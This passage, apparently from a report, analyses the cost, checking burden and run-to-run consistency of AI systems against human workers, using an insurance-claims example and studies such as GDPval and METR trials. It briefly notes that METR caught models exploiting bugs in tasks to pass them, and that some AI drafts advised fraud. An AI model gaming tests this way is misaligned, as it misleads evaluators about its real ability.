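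| Failures | Wrong answers, crashes, runs that hit a limit | Wrong or abandoned work |
| Waiting for work | Reserved hardware that nobody is using | Idle time |
| Set-up | Connecting it to other software, writing instructions, testing | Hiring and training |
| Overheads | Maintenance and monitoring | Payroll taxes, office space, management |

Leaving out a row can change the result considerably. In METR's NanoGPT study, a comparison based on tokens would have excluded the cost of the experiments, which was most of the total.

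Set-up costs matter most when there is little work to do. The accuracy test of 1,240 claims described earlier costs $32,240, including both the examiner's time and the AI system's. That adds 32 cents per claim when spread over 100,000 claims, but $32 when spread over 1,000, which is more than the examiner charges to decide a claim. At a saving of $24 a claim, the insurer recovers the cost of the test after about 1,340 claims. An insurer that has already run the test should ignore its cost, along with any past spending on training the examiner, when deciding who handles the next claim.

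Keeping queues short means paying examiners for some idle time, which raises the cost per claim. An examiner who earns $50 an hour and can handle two claims an hour costs $25 a claim only if they always have work. If 1.8 claims arrive per hour, the insurer pays $27.78 for each, and the average turnaround is five hours. If only one claim arrives per hour, turnaround drops to an hour but each claim costs $50, unless the examiner has other useful work to do in the gaps. When a customer pays for an AI system by the token, the provider usually bears the cost of idle capacity.

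### Whose wage?

The human cost per correct result is proportional to the wage. At $50 an hour, the examiner costs 25 times as much as the AI system. That ratio would fall to 5 at $10 an hour and rise to 50 at $100 an hour.

Erol and colleagues measured the effect by pricing the same expertise first in the United States and then in India:

| Problems | US expert | Indian expert | Best model plus US expert | Best model plus Indian expert |
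|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | $0.56 | $0.11 | $0.02 |
| MATH-500 | $12 | $2.73 | $0.21 | $0.06 |
| AIME | $20 | $4.55 | $2.03 | $0.49 |
| GPQA-Diamond | $58 | $29.17 | $8.07 | $4.13 |

An expert in India costs half as much for graduate science and about a sixth as much for school mathematics. The cost ratio between an expert and a model alone would change by the same factors. Adding a model to an expert cuts the cost by nearly the same factor in both countries, about ten on AIME and seven on GPQA-Diamond, because expert pay makes up most of the combined cost in both.

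These human costs are rough even for the United States. Tutors' rates for the AIME range from $45 to $100 an hour, and Erol and colleagues used the top of the range to make near-perfect accuracy more plausible. For GPQA-Diamond, they multiplied the $100 an hour paid to experts by the roughly 35 minutes that skilled non-experts spent on a question. An expert might be much faster, and therefore cheaper. Experts might also get some questions wrong, so assuming they are always right can understate the human cost per correct answer. For example, examiners who are 90% accurate cost 11% more per correct decision than per decision.

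### Price charged and cost of supply

The claims system's $1 is what the provider charges, and the provider may spend much more or much less to run it. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) separates three amounts. The listed price is the public rate per token. The query price is that rate multiplied by the number of tokens the model writes. The generation cost is what the provider spends to produce those tokens. Outsiders seldom know the generation cost, and the paper's experiments assume that every provider applies the same percentage markup to it.

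Competition can change prices much more than supply costs change. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the ratio of per-token prices for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to those for ordinary models. The ratio fell from 83 to 0.51 within two quarters, which the paper attributes to the arrival of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable weights. Supply costs can't plausibly have fallen 160-fold in six months, although the mix of models on sale probably affected the ratio too.

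An insurer choosing between the examiner and the AI system needs to know the price it will pay. Someone predicting how long AI work will stay cheap needs to know what the work costs the provider, because a provider that sells below cost may raise its price later, and one with a large margin can cut its price as soon as a rival appears.

The ratio can also go out of date quickly. According to *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, the cost of a given level of capability has fallen about tenfold a year. If that continued and wages stayed the same, the examiner would go from costing 25 times as much as the AI system to costing 250 times as much within a year.

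### Listed prices and actual bills

The cost of using an AI model depends on both its listed price, which buyers often compare, and the number of tokens it uses, which varies greatly between models. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the total cost of running eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks. In 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more in total. An earlier version, with nine sets of tasks, put the share at 21.8%. The later version added multi-step agent tasks and at least one newer model, so the increase doesn't mean that reversals are becoming more common.

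In the earlier version, Chen and colleagues added the price of a million input tokens to the price of a million output tokens. The total was $3.50 for Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 for GPT-5.2, but running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2. The main reason was reasoning tokens, which providers bill as output although users usually don't see them. On one AIME problem, both models answered correctly and wrote explanations of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, which made Gemini's answer about 2.5 times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals between listed price and actual cost disappeared.

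In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions despite its lower listed price, but this is less informative than it looks because Haiku was running without extended reasoning. Between two models that both reasoned, the largest reversal in the earlier version's results was about ninefold. On one set of factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $367 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41, although Opus had about twice the listed price. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that the study used one reasoning setting per model and analysed cost separately from quality. The study therefore shows that listed prices don't reliably predict total cost, but it doesn't show which model costs less per correct answer, since a model with a higher total cost could still be cheaper by that measure.

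The cost of running the same model on the same question can vary. Chen and colleagues gave three models each AIME question six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and the largest difference was 9.7-fold, for GPT-5 Mini on one question. This variation makes it hard to budget for a single task, but it mostly averages out over many. If claims varied from run to run as much as these questions did, the average cost over 1,240 claims would typically be off by less than 1%. Differences between easy and hard claims matter more. On several sets of tasks, the standard deviation of cost across questions was more than twice the average cost, which would leave an uncertainty of about 11% either way on the same 1,240 claims. An insurer should therefore estimate its bill from a pilot on at least a few hundred of its own claims, instead of multiplying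 a listed price by a guess at the number of tokens.

### Whether the advantage lasts on long tasks

AI's cost advantage might shrink as tasks get longer, because an agent writes more and keeps rereading its earlier work. Two calculations from METR's time-horizon data give opposite results on whether this happens.

The budget calculation, from December 2025, uses a METR chart of the time horizon that each agent reaches at different spending limits per task. Dividing the limit by the horizon gives a cost for each hour the task would take a person. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, the latter matching the cost of the human software engineers on the chart. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest point and $350 an hour where its horizon levelled off at about an hour and a half. Across the models, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs.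 If that pattern held, agents would first manage long tasks at prices few employers would pay, and real use would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. But the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of GPT-5 and o3 from the prices of o1, an expensive older model.

The run-by-run calculation, from 2026, divides the cost of each successful AI run by the cost of human work on the same task, using tasks close in length to each model's 50% horizon. For recent models the median ratio is roughly 3%, and it has not risen from one generation to the next. When the AI's spending is limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubles about every three months, so the limit hardly slows progress.

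Most of the disagreement comes from treating a spending limit as the amount spent. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the model needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so it depends partly on successes at tasks that take people four hours or more, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Dividing that limit by a horizon of under two hours therefore exaggerates the hourly cost. The exaggeration ranged from 9-fold to 64-fold across the models compared.

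The 3% figure is too low to be a cost per correct result. At the 50% horizon, half of all runs fail. If a failure costs as much as a success, the cost of each success doubles to 6% of the human cost, and if a failure costs three times as much, it reaches 12%. A median also doesn't reflect how expensive the costliest runs are, and the buyer still has to pay for them. The costs are estimates based on total token counts and the average of each model's input and output prices. The tasks an agent completes are also probably cheaper than the ones it fails.

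Even with these corrections, the agents cost far less than people. The corrections would create an upward trend only if they grew from one model to the next, and including failed runs showed no sign of that. The two calculations conflict about the trend, but the run-by-run version is better evidence because it covers more models and uses actual spending. A spending limit is still the right figure for a buyer who has to budget before a run.

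Neither calculation covers tasks that take people several weeks, and both use tasks with a clear pass mark. The comparison may be different for open-ended work, since people were more cost-effective at larger budgets in METR's NanoGPT study.

### The accountants study

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a comparison of people and AI on accounting work. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, to do four month-end closing tasks without AI. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Their average score was about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. At the median US accountant's wage, each item on the scoring list that the accountants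 got right cost $10.35, which is 49 times the $0.21 it cost with Claude.

That 49-fold ratio reflects both price and accuracy. If the accountants met about 37% of the items they attempted, they cost roughly $3.83 per item attempted, or 18 times as much as Claude. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 2.7, comes from Claude's higher score. Costs can't be compared at Claude's level of accuracy, because even the best accountant scored no higher than about 90%. At the accountants' level, the fair comparison would be with the cheapest model that scores 37%. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that score in spring 2025, so the ratio at matched accuracy could be larger or smaller than 49.

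The tasks also suit AI unusually well, although Mercor originally designed them to defeat AI models. They contain hidden requirements that build on one another, so one overlooked number can ruin most of a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants couldn't ask colleagues for help and didn't know the company whose books they were closing. Barton says that the tasks happened to test what models do best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out client communication and other less structured work. The tasks were also simplified, and on the original versions the best score in Mercor's summer results was 56.4%, by Claude Fable 5.

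Twenty successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%, and four tasks are a small sample of accounting. Including overheads would raise the accountants' cost, and including set-up and checking would raise Claude's.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject because its business depends on AI developers paying for expert work to train and test their models. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. Barton acknowledges the tasks' weaknesses and writes that the company considered withholding the results for fear that people would misinterpret them. The study is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 does this narrow kind of work better and more cheaply than experienced accountants working alone, but the 49-fold figure is a poor basis for estimating what an accounting firm would save.

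## Counting the cost of checking, repair and missed errors

An AI system's speed and price cover only the part of the job the AI does. Somebody often has to read its work, redo what is wrong and deal later with mistakes that nobody noticed. This extra work can cancel most of the AI's advantage, as OpenAI found when it estimated how much time its models could save professionals.

### GDPval's formula

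*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's results with a human expert's without being told which was which. A model's win rate *w* is the share of comparisons in which these graders preferred its work. It seems to include ties, since CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of tasks and the paper gives GPT-5's win rate as 39.0%.

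Suppose an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time and *H* the time the expert needs without AI. On the 220 tasks in the analysis, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time was

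4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but the expert using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone. The cost advantage also shrank, from 474 times to 1.18 times, because each review cost $86, while a draft cost less than a dollar.

An expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one passes. The expected time is then (*M* + *R*)/*w*, which is the cost-of-pass from the previous section measured in minutes. For GPT-5 this is about 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39.

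| Model | Win rate | Speedup with no checking | One draft, then redo | Repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model, but it would have made the expert slower. A draft saves time only if the win rate is higher than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, or about 28% with GPT-5's times. Below that, the expert loses more time reviewing bad drafts than the good ones save.

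The formula understates the speedup in one respect, because it assumes that the expert starts again whenever a draft loses. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often judged them usable but weaker than the expert's work. Only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only the drafts rated that way, the speedup from one draft would be about 2.2.

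In other respects, the formula makes the model look better than it is. It leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, although about 3% of the losing drafts were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The review time is also only a proxy, based on how long graders took to assess the work.

### Newer scores

Newer models have superseded all four in the table. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 won or tied 80.3%. With GPT-5's drafting and review times, GPT-5.5's rate would give a speedup of 2.3 from one draft and 3.0 from repeated drafts. These speedups are only illustrative, because a better draft may take less time to review, or more if its errors are harder to spot.

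The newest speedup range that accounts for review is still for GPT-5. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats the time needed to fix a losing draft as unknown, anywhere from none to a full redo, and gets a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper end is 404/113.5. By Amdahl's law, even a perfect model that wrote instantly could not raise the speedup above 3.7 while review took 109 minutes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needs 24 turns for a GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but faster drafting can save only a few minutes here.

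More recent results are also harder to put into the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a version of the test, as Elo ratings, which rank models against one another. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748, but these ratings don't show how often a professional would accept either model's work.

Acceptance rates also vary widely between tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, at least as well as a paid professional. GPT-5.5 did so on 6.3% of projects and Fable 5 on 15.8%. If reviewing those projects took as large a share of the professional's time as on GDPval, asking either model for a draft would waste time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of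 six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. An employer therefore needs to measure the acceptance rate on its own work.

### Reviewing both sides or neither

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier examples again spends ten minutes, or $8.33, on each of the AI system's decisions. The reviewer looks for faults in the reasoning, such as a misread policy, and in this example flags every wrong decision and no right ones. The examiner then works through the flagged claims from the beginning. The average claim takes

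3 + 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 16 minutes

and costs

$1 + $8.33 + 0.1 × $25 = $11.83

The AI system's advantage over an examiner who takes 30 minutes and costs $25 falls from 10 times to 1.9 times in speed and from 25 times to 2.1 times in cost.

But accuracy is no longer matched. If the examiner gets 90% of the flagged claims right, the final accuracy is 90% + 0.1 × 90% = 99%, while the examiner working alone is still at 90%. (The 99% is probably optimistic, because claims that confuse the AI system may also be hard for people.) The same reviewer could improve the examiner's work too, with a colleague redoing the mistakes:

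| | AI system | Examiner | AI advantage in speed and cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewed | 3 minutes, $1 | 30 minutes, $25 | 10 and 25 times | 90% for both |
| Both reviewed | 16 minutes, $11.83 | 43 minutes, $35.83 | 2.7 and 3.0 times | 99% for both |
| Only the AI reviewed | 16 minutes, $11.83 | 30 minutes, $25 | 1.9 and 2.1 times | 99% and 90% |

A comparison is fair if both the AI's work and the person's work are reviewed, or if neither is. Reviewing only the AI's work counts the cost of the review against the AI without crediting it for the accuracy gained. GDPval's formula has this flaw, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the review that a professional's work would often get.

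An insurer may still have good reasons to review only the AI, for instance if its examiners have a long record and the system has none. It should then compare the reviewed system with the cheapest way for people to reach 99%. One examiner working alone would need five hours per claim to reach that accuracy, based on the speed-accuracy curve used earlier, so 43 minutes per claim with a review is the better human benchmark.

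### The break-even cost of a missed error

Lijo's title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once and then spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Timing people who use an AI tool can similarly overstate the time saved if nobody counts the errors that get through.

Lijo proposes comparing two complete workflows, one with AI and one without, each timed until somebody hands over the result. An auditor who doesn't know which workflow produced which result then counts the remaining errors. If the AI workflow is faster and has no more errors, it is simply better. If it is faster but lets through more errors, the decision depends on what an error costs:

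break-even cost = time saved per task / extra errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves 18/0.03 = 600 minutes for each extra error. It is worth using only if dealing with a missed error takes less than ten hours on average. Health economists judge treatments with the same kind of ratio, using money and health in place of minutes and errors.

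The calculation also shows whether a review is worthwhile. Dropping the review of the claims system saves $10.83 a claim and raises the error rate from 1% to 10%, so the review breaks even if a wrong decision costs an average of $10.83/0.09, or about $120. The insurer should keep the review if the average is higher. Wrongly rejecting a claim for a house fire surely costs more than $120, while wrongly paying for a lost umbrella costs less.

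### How much checking is worthwhile

A reviewer can also spend less time checking each draft instead of skipping the check. To work out how long a check should last, Lijo adapts a model from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s.

Let *q* be the probability that a draft contains an error, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. A check lasting *V* minutes finds the error with probability 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ). If κ is five minutes, for example, a ten-minute check finds 86% of errors, so the perfect ten-minute review in the claims example was generous. An error takes *r* minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs *c* minutes later if not. The expected total for checking, repair and missed errors is

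*V* + *q*[(1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ))*r* + *e*^(−*V*/κ)*c*]

The reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves less than a minute of later trouble. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length for a check:

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*₀), with *q*₀ = κ/(*c* − *r*)

If the error rate *q* is below *q*₀, it is best not to check. With κ = 5, *r* = 10 and *c* = 600, *q*₀ is about 0.85%. With the same values, a reviewer whose AI system makes errors in 10% of drafts should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft.

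The share of drafts with an error after this check is *q* × *e*^(−*V*/κ), which equals *q*₀. It is 0.85% whether the AI made errors in 10% of drafts or 30%. In this model, the reviewer responds to a more accurate AI by checking less, so the work gets faster, but final accuracy improves only once the AI's error rate drops below *q*₀. Making errors easier to find, perhaps by having the AI cite the policy clause behind each decision, lowers κ and so reduces the errors that get through.

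The result depends on five assumptions:

- Each draft has at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding an error that is there stays the same from minute to minute.
- Repairs always work.
- The reviewer minimises total time, including the later cost of missed errors, and knows the AI's error rate.
- The reviewer decides in advance how long to check, and doesn't stop at the first error.

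Real reviews will break some of these assumptions. The claims example breaks the third, since the examiner gets some of the returned claims wrong. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, 0.77% of drafts still have an error when the AI's error rate is 10%, and 0.60% when it is 30%, so the more accurate AI produces slightly worse final work. The logarithmic formula also fails if errors become easier or harder to find during the check.

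Whatever the pattern of search, a reviewer who believes the AI is more accurate than it is will check the same amount or less, and will miss at least as many errors. In the numerical example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are loses only 7 minutes.

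All of this follows from the assumptions. Lijo tested two of the predictions, and only on an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short financial briefs, the experimenter planted a wrong figure in some of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked them by looking up figures in company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. As predicted, the reviewer checked more when told that errors were common. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine lines or none, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. When the true error rate was 30% but the reviewer was told 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

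The experiment supports the prediction about trust for one AI model whose instructions specified its costs. It did not test whether a more accurate AI leaves final quality unchanged, because checking all nine lines caught every planted error. It also did not test whether making errors easier to find helps, and it provides no direct evidence about human reviewers.

### Trials of people working with AI

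In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points.

When Lijo reanalysed the data, the size of the slowdown depended on the type of average. The 19% is the typical proportional change per task, but total hours rose by 24%. Another method for small samples gives an interval that just includes zero. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data only narrow the share of tasks on which AI saved time to somewhere between 3% and 82%.

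*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR began in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

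METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers couldn't say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

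Other ways of measuring how much AI speeds up work have their own problems. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long a software engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff. The estimates implied that AI made the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. METR's later experiment on a fixed research task gave everyone an AI model. This avoided making anyone work without one, but it also means the experiment can't show how AI compares with no AI.

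The clearest example of faster but worse work comes from a trial with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On tasks within GPT-4's strengths, consultants who had the model were 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers had also chosen a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo gives the results and calculates the break-even costs:

| Consultants | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of an error |
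|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | |
| With GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Few clients could undo bad business advice that quickly. The pattern fits Lijo's prediction about people who trust the AI too much, but the consultants may also have checked little because mistakes in an experiment had few consequences for them. AI had the opposite effect in another trial that Lijo cites, where doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned better.

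These trials measure a person and an AI working together, so the results depend on when people choose to use the AI, how they instruct it and how carefully they check its work. Both groups of consultants used GPT-4, but the group given a short introduction to prompting was less accurate by more than ten percentage points. The 19% slowdown could occur even if the AI writes code many times faster than a developer, because the developer may spend more time reading and correcting the code than the AI saved. The trials therefore can't show whether an AI system alone matches people or how much faster it is.

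A trial can show an employer whether to give staff an AI tool if it follows the work far enough. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI coding agents made coding more productive, but output rose by less than coding productivity did. Reviews took longer, and more code updates needed revision. A trial that stopped measuring when developers submitted their code would have missed the extra review time and revisions.

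### When checking can be dropped

Checking costs almost nothing when a machine can do it. A proof checker can accept or reject an AI's mathematical proof without a reviewer, and a good set of tests can do much of the same for code. But tests catch only the errors they cover, and METR has caught models exploiting bugs in its tasks to pass. Software could confirm that an insurance policy was in force on the day of an accident, but not that the claimant's story is true.

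People can also skip the check when mistakes are cheap. The claims reviewer costs more than they save if the average wrong decision costs less than $120. The insurer could let the AI system approve small claims unchecked, since wrongly paying one costs little more than the claim itself, and have a person review every rejection and every large payment. Similarly, in the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read only the examinations that the AI system scored as riskiest.

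If mistakes are expensive, the insurer needs evidence that they are rare enough. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit, and an audit finds no errors. The number of drafts audited must then be about 3 divided by that limit. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85%, the insurer would need 352 drafts in a row without an error before it could skip the check. Auditors have to draw these drafts from the kind of work that the AI will do unchecked, and repeat the audit when the provider changes the model.

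Dropping the review can still be justified when an audit finds errors. If the claims system made 124 errors in the 1,240-claim test described earlier, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11.7%. At that rate, the break-even cost is about $107 instead of $120, so a cautious insurer would skip the review only where the average wrong decision costs less than that.

Continuing to check a reliable system can be wasteful. In Lijo's experiment, Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. For 20 of them, having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long, and the reviews corrected nothing. At the experiment's prices, a full check is worth its price only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, and about 67 briefs without an error would have been enough to show that the rate was lower.

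## Testing consistency and endurance

Two systems can both be 90% accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. One might always get the same 10% of claims wrong, as in the earlier example of retries. The other might err at random, with a 10% chance of getting any given claim wrong on each run.

If the insurer runs the random system five times on one claim, the chance that all five decisions are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The fixed system is right all five times on 90% of claims and never right on the rest.

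### When voting helps

AI runs are cheap enough to repeat. Five runs cost $5, a fifth of the examiner's price, and the insurer can follow the majority. With the random system, the majority is right with probability

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991

On the curve used earlier, an examiner would need nearly six hours and $292 to be that accurate. With the fixed system, the majority answer is still right on only 90% of claims, so spending the extra $4 does not improve accuracy.

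The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the logic of such votes in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. An AI system can break either condition on some claims while its average accuracy stays at 90%:

| Pattern of errors | One run | All five runs right | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of runs for every claim | 90% | 59% | 99.1% |
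| Always right on 90% of claims, never on 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always right on 80% of claims, half the time on 20% | 90% | 80.6% | 90% |
| Always right on 85% of claims, a third of the time on 15% | 90% | 85.1% | 88.1% |

In the last row, voting makes the system worse because the majority is usually wrong on the difficult claims. Cheap repeated runs therefore improve accuracy only where errors are independent, with no group of claims that most runs get wrong. The claims system's accuracy levels off below 92.5% however much the insurer spends, so its errors are probably closer to the fixed pattern.

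One advantage of fixed errors is that an audit can reveal which kinds of claim to send to an examiner. But a customer whose valid claim is among the 10% the system gets wrong will lose every appeal that the same system decides. With random errors, a fraudster who files the same false claim five times has a 41% chance of at least one approval.

### Measures for repeated runs

Researchers who test AI agents use *pass^k* to mean the share of tasks that a system gets right on all of *k* runs. The evaluator runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The unbiased estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. For example, if a system succeeds on four of five runs, its estimated *pass^2* for that task is 6/10, or 60%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all tasks.

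Two shortcuts can give wrong answers. Raising the average accuracy to the power *k* gives 59% for both systems, although the fixed system's true figure is 90%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead raises each task's measured success rate to the power *k*. This works with many runs per task, but with only five it would give the random system about 70% on average, when the true figure is 59%.

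Splitting the variance in results shows whether errors come from differences between runs or between tasks. If *p* is the chance of success on a given task, the variance between runs of that task is *p*(1 − *p*). The total variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks plus the variance of *p* across tasks. Both systems have a total variance of 0.09, but all of it is between runs of the same task for the random system and between tasks for the fixed system.

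Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, rescale the run-to-run variance into a score for "outcome consistency", the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the system's chance of success on a task. A system that always gives the same result on each task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. The random system scores 0.64 and the fixed one scores 1. A system that is always wrong also scores 1, so an evaluator has to report accuracy next to the score. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. A system with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64, and one with 99% can't score below 0.96.

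An evaluator should record the worst result in each set of runs as well as the average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a good average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide such rare disasters.

Engineers count the error rates of very reliable systems in powers of ten, or "nines". An accuracy of 90% is one nine, 99.9% is three and 99.999% is five. *New Paper*, a post about the reliability study, argues that high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic errors is stricter, at one per billion flight hours.

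Few comparisons with people can be large enough to test reliability at those levels. By the rule given earlier, an audit needs about 3,000 claims without an error to show three nines with 95% confidence, and 300,000 to show five. The larger audit would cost $300,000 with the claims system and $7.5 million with examiners. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) made a million evaluations per model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. Both models' accuracy would round to 100% on an ordinary test, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed more than twice as often. Even when a model never failed in a million evaluations, the study could only show that its failure rate was below about five in a million.

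### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues took 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran each one five times on every task in two tests. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and reasoning, and the usable part of τ-bench has 26 customer service cases. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the overall reliability score improved much less than accuracy did over that period. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The study used only one agent set-up per test, so other set-ups might give different results.

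Newer models can be very consistent on one test and erratic on another. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models 25 solvable engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs, although the two models' first-run scores were not significantly different. But GPT-6 Astra was much less consistent on *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which had models reconstruct circuits from experiments on their pins. It passed both of its runs on only 5 of 18 tasks, and its two scores on the same task differed by 15.4 points on average.

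Judgements about evidence vary too. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI analysts decide three times whether the same simulated data supported a financial prediction. Three of the models reached the same conclusion every time on 70–85% of datasets, depending on the model and the data. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, did so on 15–45%.

A stable total score is poor evidence of stable answers. If the random system decided the same 1,240 claims repeatedly, its score would typically move by less than one point, even though it would get a different 10% of claims wrong each time. *AgentLens* (2026) found this in practice when it ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model passed some runs and failed others on 16 of the scenarios.

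The total score can also vary enough between runs to affect a comparison with people. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of real software problems. Scores based on one run per problem differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. In a test with a 3-point margin, the choice of run alone could decide whether an AI system was judged to match people.

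Consistency also means treating equivalent tasks alike, such as the same insurance claim in different words. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing for these two kinds of consistency. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that differ only in irrelevant details. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when someone rephrased their instructions. Customers will describe the same accident in many ways, so an insurer needs to test both kinds of reliability. It should also spread the runs over several days, as *GardenBench* (2026) does with a daily test, because a provider may change its service.

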